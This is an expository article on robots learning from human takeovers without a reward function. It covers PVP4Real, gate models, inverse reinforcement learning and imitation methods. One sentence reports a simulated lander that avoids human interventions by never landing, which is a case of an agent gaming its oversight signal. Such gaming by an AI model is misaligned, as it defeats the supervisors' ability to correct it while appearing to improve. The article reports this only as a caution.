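# Learning robot policies from human interventions without a reward function

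## How a robot learns from human takeovers when no reward is defined

In learning from interventions, a robot acts on its own while a person watches. When the robot does something the person does not want, the person briefly takes control and then hands it back. A learning algorithm uses recordings of these sessions to adjust the robot's behavior, often while a session is still running. The method does not require anyone to write a reward function, but it does need the attention of a person who can do the task.

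In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) describe training a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot at the University of California, Los Angeles, with a method they call PVP4Real. In one task, the robot has to travel along a corridor about 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, past obstacles and pedestrians. It has to work out what the person wants using only a record of each step: the robot's situation, the action it proposed, whether the person was in control, the person's action if so, and the situation that followed.

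### States, actions, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error using a numerical score. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, describes a task in terms of states and actions. A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, and an *action* $a$ is the command the robot issues in it. In the corridor, the action is a pair of numbers, forward speed and turning speed, and the robot represents the state as a stack of its last five color and depth images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Executing $a$ in $s$ leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which the robot does not know in advance.

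A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training a robot means changing its policy. Peng and colleagues write $\pi_n$ for the robot's policy (n for novice) and $\pi_h$ for the human's.

A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores one action in one state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, in which a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* is the return to expect after taking a particular action and following the policy from then on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the usual definition, which for a task without a fixed end reads

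$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

With good Q-values in hand, acting is easy: choose the action with the highest one.

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* estimates Q-values without waiting for the end of a run. It moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

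Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the only reward is 1, for the action that brings the robot to the end of the corridor. That action gets value 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The update needs a state, the action the robot's body actually executed there, and the state that resulted, all from the same step. Takeovers separate these three, as explained below.

### The difficulty of writing a reward for a corridor

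A learner needs some signal of how well it is doing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how a human expert can provide one by either scoring the behavior or demonstrating the task. Scoring sounds easier for a delivery robot, since the aim is to reach the destination without hitting anyone.

Published reward functions for this kind of task are longer than that. The one in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the robot 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 20 for colliding with a person. Within 25 cm of a person, the robot loses points in proportion to how close it gets. Otherwise it gains 4 points per meter of progress, and it loses 0.025 points every time step. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses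 a similar list with different values: 1 for arrival, minus 0.5 for hitting a person, minus 0.05 for hitting an object, and further terms for progress and for turning too fast. The penalty for hitting a person is thus twice the reward for arrival in the first function and half of it in the second. The other terms differ too, so this ratio is not a full comparison, but it seems unlikely that both sets of numbers match what a given building manager wants.

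Reward weights also interact. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), on a walking robot that keeps its distance from pedestrians according to their emotions, reports that a larger penalty for entering someone's discomfort zone, such as 0.6 instead of the final design's 0.1, made the robot intrude less often but take longer to arrive. The designers tuned the weights by hand and settled for a combination they call suboptimal. There is also no fixed list of terms to include. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, adds penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians or cutting through a space where people are interacting, and warns that too much weight on such norms can overfit the robot to one style of navigation.

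Even a perfect version of either crowd-navigation reward above would need to be given the distance to the nearest person and the position of the goal. The robot in the corridor has a camera and no information about its location, so someone would first have to build a system to measure those quantities in the real building. The robot would then have to explore, which in a corridor with people means trying actions that cause collisions.

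### Why copying a good driver is not enough

The other option is to have a person drive the robot down the corridor a few times and train the policy to copy the person's actions. *Behavior cloning* does this with ordinary supervised learning. It minimizes $-\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)$, averaged over the recorded pairs of state $s$ and human action $a_h$, which makes the recorded actions more likely under the policy.

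A cloned policy can fail in states missing from the recording. A competent driver keeps near the middle of the corridor, so the training images mostly show the middle. When the policy makes a small steering error, it receives an image slightly unlike any in its training data and then makes a larger error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that training covers the demonstrated states but misses the ones that the policy's own mistakes produce, so a low error on the recorded data does not guarantee a successful run. Peng and colleagues saw this with their cloned robot, which tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions such as facing the wall.

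How fast the error grows depends on the kind of action. When actions are discrete, like moves on a chess board, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, according to earlier theory. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, like speeds, the error during execution is in some problems exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error on the expert's data. This happens even if the physical system damps out small disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to any algorithm that learns from the expert's data alone and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

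That exponential growth is a worst case over constructed problems, and the same paper shows ways around it. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) did better in its simulations, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Plain cloning also works if the expert's data spread widely enough over the possible states. But the paper also proves that if the system amplifies disturbances, no method can in general avoid the exponential growth without further interaction with the expert or the environment.

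Interactive methods let the robot make mistakes and record how the expert responds. DAgger, an early example, asks the expert for the right action in states reached partly through the learner's own actions. In its usual form, a weighted random choice at each step decides whether the robot executes the expert's action or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this works poorly with human experts. A driver whose steering only sometimes affects the car perceives a lag and begins to overcorrect, which corrupts the labels the algorithm is collecting. In their variant, the human takes over on seeing trouble and keeps exclusive control until handing it back. PVP4Real keeps this arrangement.

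### How a takeover differs from other feedback

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, by Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, surveys the many forms of teaching that keep a person in the training loop. Takeovers are easy to confuse with related forms.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a full demonstration almost always covers an entire episode. The human also chooses where a demonstration starts, whereas a takeover covers a few steps and starts in whatever situation the robot has reached. In a comparison of trajectories, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. This ranks whole stretches of behavior after the fact but doesn't show what to do at any moment. An approve or disapprove button marks the robot's actions as right or wrong, much as a takeover does, but doesn't supply a replacement action.

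Robot-requested takeovers are the closest alternative to human-initiated ones. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, contrast the two by how much monitoring they require. A robot that asks for help frees the supervisor from constant monitoring, but the timing then reflects the robot's own criterion, often its uncertainty, and may not match when a person would have stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by having a second learning agent handle the timing, the corrective action and the return of control, with the human as a backstop. When a person takes over unasked, the timing provides information about that person.

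### The interaction loop

PVP4Real repeats the following cycle every 0.2 s, or five times a second.

1. The robot receives an observation $s$ from its sensors.
2. Its policy $\pi_n$ proposes an action $a_n$.
3. The system checks whether the person is in control and sets the intervention flag $I$ to 1 if so and to 0 if not.
4. With $I = 0$, the robot executes its own proposal and the entry for the human action stays empty. With $I = 1$, it executes the human action $a_h$, which comes from a joystick.
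5. The world moves on and the robot observes the next state $s'$.
6. The system stores the transition $(s, a_n, a_h, I, s')$. It goes into the human buffer if the person was in control and into the robot buffer otherwise.

After each cycle, the algorithm draws 1,024 transitions from each buffer and updates the policy and a network that estimates Q-values. Training takes 2,000 cycles, or just under seven minutes of driving.

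While the human is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions $a_n$, which the system records but does not execute. Ordinary demonstration logs, by contrast, contain only the demonstrator's actions.

The two buffers come from an earlier method by the same group, Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP (NeurIPS 2023). Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* why they draw equal numbers of transitions from each. As the robot improves, takeovers become rare, and in a single buffer the robot's own steps would far outnumber them. Their example is a simulated car that sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode. The person had shown it how several times, but the maneuver is brief and left few transitions to learn from.

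Seen from outside, the thing driving down the corridor is a mixture of two drivers. Peng and colleagues write its behavior as

$$\pi_b(\cdot \mid s) = (1 - I(s))\,\pi_n(\cdot \mid s) + I(s)\,\pi_h(\cdot \mid s).$$

The term "reward-free" covers two slightly different situations. In the corridor, no score exists. The driving simulators used to test the methods do compute a score, but the algorithm has no access to it. In the PVP experiments, the human supervisors knew the goal of the task and how the success rate was computed, so their takeovers may well give the robot some information about that score.

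Without a reward, the robot has only the logged transitions to learn from. Peng and colleagues describe their key challenge as "how we can effectively utilize these transitions to recover human preferences" and how to train a policy that performs well with no human present. They fit high Q-values to human actions and low Q-values to the robot's proposed actions that humans overrode.

### Six steps beside a wall

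In a hypothetical example, a robot drifts toward a corridor wall at 0.3 m/s, or 6 cm per step. When it is 0.40 m from the wall, a person takes over, steers it away for two steps, then lets go.

| Step | Distance to wall at start of step | Robot's action $a_n$ | Flag $I$ | Human action $a_h$ | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 m | toward the wall | 0 | empty | robot |
| 1 | 0.52 m | toward the wall | 0 | empty | robot |
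| 2 | 0.46 m | toward the wall | 0 | empty | robot |
| 3 | 0.40 m | toward the wall | 1 | away from the wall | human |
| 4 | increasing | away from the wall | 1 | away from the wall | human |
| 5 | increasing | along the corridor | 0 | empty | robot |

Steps 2 and 5 have the same flag, although the robot was heading for the wall at step 2 and driving properly at step 5. At step 4, the robot's proposal already agreed with the human's action because its policy steers correctly from that view, but the flag is still 1 because the person had not yet let go.

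### Two ways to write the gate

The *gate* is the rule by which the person decides when to be in control. The robot observes only the rule's output, the flag $I$. Interpreting the flag therefore requires an assumption about what the rule depends on, and the two papers by the Los Angeles group formalize the rule differently.

In PVP4Real, the gate $I(s)$ depends only on the state. Kelly and colleagues had used the same form, with the human in control whenever the state lies outside a "permitted set" that the human regards as safe. Under this gate, step 3 means that the person considered it unsafe to leave this robot in control 0.40 m from the wall. In the earlier PVP paper, the gate $I(s, a_n)$ also depends on the robot's proposed action $a_n$. The takeover is a judgment on $a_n$ only under this second gate. Here step 3 means that the person objected to steering toward the wall from there,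 and might not have taken over if the robot had already been turning back.

The difference may be partly shorthand. In the simulations for PVP4Real, a trained driving policy stands in for the human and takes over when its own probability of choosing the robot's action is below 0.05. PVP4Real writes this rule as $I(s)$, but the rule also depends on the action. If the robot's policy is deterministic, $s$ determines $a_n$ and the two notations agree, though only until the next update. The policy changes during training, so the same spot in the corridor can lead to a takeover in the first minute and none in the fifth, and the buffers mix takeover flags from all versions of the policy.

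The two forms predict different data when the robot's policy chooses at random. Suppose that in some state the robot proposes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the person overrides every left and no right. Then the robot itself never executes a left turn, and the chance of a takeover is 0.7. But with $I(s) = 0.7$, the mixture formula above predicts that the robot turns left unopposed on $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of visits. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) returns to the gate with two inputs. Its mixture adds the probabilities of the two ways an action can be executed. Either the robot proposes it and the person allows it, or the person rejects the robot's proposal and then chooses that action. In the example, the robot's own left turns get probability $0.7 \times (1 - 1) = 0$, and the human drives on 70% of visits.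 The robot buffer in this version holds only proposals the person allowed, whereas with the one-input gate $I(s)$ it holds an unfiltered sample of what the robot does in states where the person leaves it alone.

The two-input gate fits step 4 badly, because the person stayed in control even though they had nothing to object to in the robot's proposal. Starting a takeover and continuing one seem to be different decisions. Cai and colleagues, in their work on robot-requested help, give them separate rules. Under the rule for continuing, the robot stops asking for help once its proposed action is close enough to the human's, which here would be at step 4. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which does keep a task reward, describes the human as a gate plus a separate human policy and lets both depend on recent history. Such a gate can respond to the whole drift from 0.58 m to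 0.40 m, while the others use only the last position or the last proposal.

### What never enters the log

At step 3 the log holds the robot's proposed action and the state that followed, but the proposal did not cause that state. The drift speed implies that, had the robot kept going, it would have been 0.34 m from the wall one step later and touched it after about 1.3 s, but the log contains no record of that outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this missing outcome to distinguish interventions from corrections made after the robot has finished, when the uncorrected run can be examined. The missing outcome is also an obstacle for TD learning. Peng and colleagues point out in the PVP paper that an overridden action has no update target, because the update needs the next state, and that going back to try the action is no solution when it may be dangerous.

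The log also has no human action for any step without a takeover. It therefore doesn't show whether the person at step 0 would have steered just as the robot did, or would have preferred to steer away but decided that 0.58 m didn't justify taking over. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, by Cai and colleagues, deals with the same gap. It trains the robot on predictions of the states it would have reached had nobody intervened, and no human ever acted in those states. The method fills the gap by copying the human's action from the moment of the takeover into the predicted states that follow, and the paper's bound on the method's error includes a term for how wrong this substitution may be.

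The person also gives no reason for taking over. As the PVP paper acknowledges, a person may take over because the robot is behaving dangerously or merely because it is making no progress, and the flag is 1 in both cases. At 0.40 m the person may have feared a collision, wanted the robot in the middle of the corridor, or wanted to clear the way for somebody coming through a door that the camera had not picked up. Kelly and colleagues' notation allows for this last possibility, since the human acts on the full state and the robot only on an observation of it. If the door was the reason, the record does not contain the cause of the takeover, and the next day the robot could receive the same five images and drift toward the wall in the same way, but with the flag at 0.

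## What it means to recover a preference, and why the record does not settle it

Peng and colleagues want PVP4Real to produce a policy that "minimizes human intervention and can best capture human preferences". With their earlier method, PVP, they also aim to emulate the person's behavior. On an easy task, one policy may do all of this. But recovering a person's preferences can mean finding a policy that acts as the person would, a policy that the person no longer interrupts, or a reward function that explains the person's behavior. A robot can learn any one of these without the other two.

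### Meeting one target and missing the others

A supervisor might take the joystick at every doorway, whatever the robot is doing, because someone once stepped out of one. She would still take over at every doorway even if the robot copied her driving perfectly. That robot would also have no reward function, only a mapping from images to speeds, and nobody could use that mapping to work out how she would want a robot with weaker brakes to drive.

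A robot can also avoid interventions without driving like the person or learning what the person values. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander that avoids interventions by never landing. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. One reason to heed this warning is that a supervisor can take over less often because they are tired.

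A robot that has exactly the right reward function and plans perfectly with it might slip past a pedestrian faster than anyone could with a joystick. The supervisor wouldn't drive that way, and will interrupt the maneuver if they don't trust it.

Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a project that does try to learn the reward function. People push a household robot to correct it, for instance when it tilts a cup, and the robot treats each push as evidence about its objective. In a study with 10 participants, the robot performed better and required less human effort when it learned from the pushes than when it merely yielded to each one and then resumed its path. Its designers had already listed the features that might matter, such as the distance to the table, so it only had to learn their weights, whereas the corridor robot has images and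 no such list.

### The inference problem

Let $R$ be the reward function that describes what the person wants. Let $p$ be the person's skill, meaning whatever turns wants into joystick movements, so that $\pi_h = p(R)$. Let $g$ be the gate, which covers the threshold at which the person objects, the time they take to react and whether they are paying attention. Writing $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to step $t$, including the current state and the robot's proposed action, the probability of the log is

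$$P(\text{log} \mid R, p, g) \;\propto\; \prod_t g(I_t \mid h_t; R)\;\pi_h(a_{h,t} \mid s_t)^{I_t}.$$

The exponent $I_t$ removes the human action from steps without a takeover. The formula omits the robot's policy and the physics of the corridor, since neither depends on $R$, $p$ or $g$. The aim is to find $R$, but $R$ affects the log only through this product. If two combinations of $R$, $p$ and $g$ give the same product at every step, no amount of driving data will distinguish them.

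Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, write out one such gate in full. Their supervisor has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so compares their own intended action with what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(I = 1 \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\big).$$

Here $Q$ scores actions by what the person wants, $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps any number to a probability, with $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. The model represents skill as noise by assuming that the person intends each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.

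Suppose there are only two actions, steering toward the wall and steering away from it, and two people are each sure that the robot will steer toward it. For the first person, steering away is worth 2 more and $c$ is 1, so when they mean to steer away they take over with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. For the second, steering away is worth 4 more and $c$ is 3, which gives the same probability. If both were equally precise, their own steering might reveal the difference, since a gap of 4 should make mistakes much rarer than a gap of 2. But if the second person is half as precise, intending actions in proportion to $\exp(Q/2)$, both mean to steer away with odds of about 7 to 1, and they take over on 76% and 74% of visits. Their logs are then nearly the same, even though the second person cares twice as much about steering away and minds the effort of taking over three times as much.

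Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this by fixing the noise level and setting $c$ by hand, and they learn the mental model together with the policy. These choices are reasonable, but they don't come from the data. In their simulations, the supervisors follow the same formula that the learner assumes, so those results can't show whether real people follow it. The formula also doesn't account for reaction time.

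### Supervisors who take over at the same moment

In the corridor example, the robot drifts toward the wall at 0.3 m/s and the person takes over when it is 0.40 m away. That person could be a supervisor who accepts 0.4 m of clearance and reacts at once. They could also be one who wants 0.7 m but takes a second to react, during which the robot moves 0.3 m closer. Or they could be a reluctant supervisor who wants 0.7 m and reacts at once, but only once the robot is 0.3 m too close for them.

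If $w$ is the clearance a person wants, $m$ the shortfall they tolerate, $\tau$ their reaction time and $v$ the drift speed, the takeover comes at a distance of

$$d = w - m - v\tau.$$

The log gives $d$ and, from successive images, a rough value for $v$. That leaves one equation with three unknowns.

The supervisors want the robot to keep different distances from the walls. Ignoring the robot's width, a clearance of 0.4 m on each side of a 2.5 m corridor leaves a strip 1.7 m wide to drive in, and a clearance of 0.7 m leaves 1.1 m. A robot that learns the wrong clearance will either drive closer to the walls than its supervisor wants or wait behind pedestrians it could have passed.

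Takeovers at other speeds help, as the formula shows:

| Supervisor | Takeover at 0.15 m/s | Takeover at 0.3 m/s | Takeover at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 0.4 m, reacts at once | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| Wants 0.7 m, reacts after 1 s | 0.55 m | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| Wants 0.7 m, tolerates 0.3 m less, reacts at once | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |

Varying the robot's speed distinguishes the slow supervisor but not the reluctant one, because speed has no effect on $w - m$. Even the evidence about reaction time depends on the person's threshold being a distance. Many people probably judge by how soon the robot will hit the wall, so they object from further away when it moves faster, which can cancel the effect of a slow reaction.

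How much attention the person gives to a choice is also unknown. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzes this problem for comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. It models the log-odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the real difference in value, $\beta$ is the attention the person gives to that difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency. For any assumed values and attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. An even split between two options may mean that they are equally good or that the difference is hard to see.

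Takeovers aren't comparisons of this kind, so the proof doesn't transfer directly, but the same ambiguity arises. If a supervisor rarely intervenes when the robot passes close to a glass door, they may not mind, or they may not have noticed the glass. Recording more takeovers in the same way won't show which is true. Xing suggests also measuring how people reach their judgments, and illustrates this with response times and gaze from a perceptual task, neither of which PVP4Real logs.

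### Many rewards for one way of driving

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer a reward function from a policy. Suppose the gate were no obstacle and the robot had the person's policy for every state. Suppose also that the person acts optimally and the robot knows how the world responds to each action. The policy still wouldn't determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

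Less trivial alternatives exist too. Take any reward function $R$ and any bounded function $F$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma F(s') - F(s).$$

Over a run without a fixed end, the added terms cancel except for $-F(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run starts, so $R$ and $R'$ rank all policies identically. For example, if $F$ is minus the remaining distance and $R$ rewards only arrival, then $R'$ also gives reward roughly in proportion to progress along the way. The same driving is optimal under both, so even a perfect record of the person's driving would not show whether they care about progress or only about arriving.

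Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determined exactly which reward functions remain possible. If the person is optimal and sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, the candidates are all the reward functions that make those same actions optimal. If the person instead makes mistakes, with the probability of an action rising exponentially with its value, and the learner knows the exact form of this relationship, fewer candidates remain, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the person thinks it is. These candidates differ only in the choice of $F$ above and in how reward is divided among the possible next states, with the average unchanged.

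These results assume that the person's whole policy is available, but intervention data contain the person's actions only during takeovers, which in the example happen only near a wall. Skalse and colleagues also show that data from an optimal person's runs leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the person never visits. A learner could use the steps without a takeover to learn about the person's preference in the middle of the corridor, but only with a model of the gate.

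Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one common solution, which is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state. In the corridor, an engineer might assume that standing still is always worth zero. This determines the other rewards if the engineer also knows the discount factor, the physics and the noise in the person's choices. But standing still in the path of a pedestrian is surely worth less than standing still in an empty corridor. The resulting model would still fit the person's behavior perfectly, so the engineer could not tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong.

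### When nobody knows how the person errs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the learner knows how a person's behavior relates to what they want. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the person's competence, biases and slips. Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy regardless of the reward. A person who steers away from a wall may want clearance and know how to steer, or may want to hit the wall and always do the opposite of what they want.

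Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second story. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning a sensible planner and reward into their perverse counterparts takes two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is hardly any longer. Other bad explanations are close to the shortest possible. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that maximizes immediate reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's policy, and this one contains almost nothing more.

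The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The further claim that sensible explanations are much longer than degenerate ones is a conjecture based on how complicated human biases seem to be, and the result about minus signs does not depend on it.

More varied data can help recover a person's reward when their planner, or way of choosing, is known. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can then identify the reward up to a constant. But if the planner is unknown, more varied data don't solve this problem, because the perverse supervisor could choose in the same perverse way in the second building. An unknown gate makes the problem worse, since one can choose the gate to reproduce the flags just as one chooses the planner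 to reproduce the actions.

Engineers rule out the conclusion that the supervisor wants to crash the robot by assuming that people mostly steer toward what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because observation alone can't establish it. In practice, the danger is systematic errors that resemble preferences. If a supervisor always reacts one second late and the robot always drifts at 0.3 m/s, a learner that models the supervisor as noisy but prompt will infer a preference for 0.4 m, and more data will only make it more confident. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions on how far behavior may depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions about the reward.

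Errors of skill are also common. When Teegavarapu and colleagues scored real corrections against a reference for the task, the human's action scored better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of them.

### Reading a takeover as a choice

So some assumption about the person has to come from outside the log. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general one. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to a possible robot behavior. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the reward of the corresponding behavior. For example, a person who can switch a robot off chooses between "off", which corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing", which corresponds to the robot completing its planned path.

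A takeover fits this form if the options are to take over or not. Let $\xi_h$ be the path that results from taking over and $\xi_n$ the path the robot would otherwise follow. With $r(\xi)$ for the total reward of a path and $\beta$ for how reliably the person chooses the better option,

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_h)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_h)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_n)}}.$$

The takeover at step 3 of the example is then evidence that the person prefers steering away to hitting the wall. All three supervisors have that preference, so the takeover does little to distinguish them. The person also has to guess at $\xi_n$, since it never happens.

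Step 2, where the robot is at 0.46 m and nobody intervenes, looks more informative but is easy to misread. The person can wait and still take over one step later, so "do nothing" has to mean "let it continue for now". To evaluate that option, the learner needs to know what the person plans to do next. If the learner instead assumes that "do nothing" means the robot completes its path, as with the off switch, it will wrongly conclude that the person chose a collision over a small effort.

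The learner may also assume the wrong set of options. The prompt supervisor could have taken over at step 2 and chose not to. The slow supervisor had already decided to take over but hadn't yet moved the joystick, so doing nothing was the only option. A learner that assumes two options at every step will infer that the slow supervisor was content with 0.46 m. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set of options, and that a mistaken one can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

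The person's steering raises the same question. *Physical AI* distinguishes protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover the task, and two steps of steering away from the wall could be either. If the person was choosing among all the ways to drive down the corridor, their path is evidence of where they want the robot to go, but if they were choosing among quick escapes, it shows only that they wanted to get away from the wall.

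### Whether a good policy is enough

Peng and colleagues answer part of this in the PVP paper, arguing that a reward is "not a necessity" because the real aim is for the robot's behavior to reflect what people prefer. Skalse and colleagues support this with a general test, by which ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A robot can drive well in this corridor without knowing whether its supervisor values progress or only arrival, because the same driving is best either way.

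The reply is weaker when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the person's action probabilities, $\log \pi_h(a \mid s)$, can always serve as the reward. This reward explains the observed behavior perfectly but can mispredict what the same person would do under different physics. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever an action's consequences differ in the new environment, the old data do not constrain its expected reward there at all. This matters for a robot that has to cope with a wet floor on its own. It may not matter much for PVP4Real, because training from scratch takes at most 15 minutes, and repeating it in each new building could be easier than finding a reward that transfers.

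The reply also assumes that the person's driving is worth copying. Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming humans among the reasons to want a reward function, and a policy that copies the person's actions also copies their mistakes. Even in an unchanged environment, a person's behavior may not determine the best policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves this for people who don't discount future rewards at the constant rate $\gamma$, and cites behavioral research suggesting that humans don't. The effect is probably small over the second or so before a collision.

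The supervisors beside the wall are a harder case because they disagree about the policy itself. Interactive training does help here. Suppose the robot learns from the takeover at 0.40 m and starts driving parallel to the wall, 0.45 m away. The prompt supervisor is satisfied. The slow supervisor takes over about a second later, so the learner can infer that 0.45 m is too close. The reluctant supervisor also wants 0.7 m but tolerates a shortfall of 0.25 m, so they don't intervene and the robot stays at 0.45 m.

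## Whether the human's action is right or only better than the robot's

At step 3 of the corridor example, the robot proposes steering toward the wall and the person steers away from it. The log therefore holds two actions for the same state, the robot's $a_n$ and the person's $a_h$. If $a_h$ is the right action, the robot should copy it. But if the person was late, startled or clumsy with the joystick, we can conclude only that $a_h$ is better than $a_n$. Some training methods copy the person's action, and others only rank it above the robot's.

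### Copying the person during takeovers

Copying needs only a small change to behavior cloning. The algorithm averages the usual loss over the steps where the flag is 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\pi_n) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\,:\,I=1}\big[\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)\big].$$

The robot's proposal $a_n$ does not appear in this loss, and neither do the steps where the robot drove itself.

HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, applies this in rounds. After each round of supervised driving, the algorithm adds the person's actions to a dataset and trains the next policy on all of it. The dataset begins with ordinary demonstrations, because an untrained policy would get into situations that a trained one never reaches, and most corrections there would be wasted.

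The test task was to steer a car between stationary cars placed about 30 m apart on a two-lane road. The starting policy learned from 10,000 recorded human actions, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than plain cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when its random switching gave the human less control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they collected too little data on the real car for these results to be more than suggestive.

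HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt", but not to train the policy. The policy is a group of networks, and the doubt in a state is how much their outputs disagree. The algorithm records the doubt at the start of each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. In simulation, the trained policy's collision rate was 12 times higher when it started in states above the threshold than in states below it. The takeovers evidently contained information about which situations were dangerous for this robot, and the cloning loss did not use it.

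### Extra weight for the difficult moments

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, moved from cars to robot arms. Many steering angles are acceptable on a road, but pushing a pod into a coffee machine allows very few movements, and a small error makes the pod hit the rim. They call the parts of a task that need such precise movement bottlenecks. They assume that people take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through. If so, takeovers show where the hard parts of a task are and how to get past them.

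Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the robot's own steps as well as the human's. Training on the corrections alone can change the policy a great deal, and the new policy then makes new mistakes that nobody has corrected. With $D_I$ for the human's steps, $D_R$ for the robot's, and $\pi_n(s)$ for the single action the policy outputs, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\sim D_I}\big\|\pi_n(s)-a_h\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n)\sim D_R}\big\|\pi_n(s)-a_n\big\|^2 .$$

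Both halves count equally, however many steps each dataset contains. In a log with 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step therefore gets nine times the weight of a robot step.

They tested it in simulation because the pandemic kept them from their robot arms. Operators used a smartphone as a motion controller to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of corrections. Each round added about a third as many human-controlled steps as the demonstrations contained. For comparison, operators also recorded the same total amount of extra data by giving full demonstrations instead of corrections.

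| Training | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

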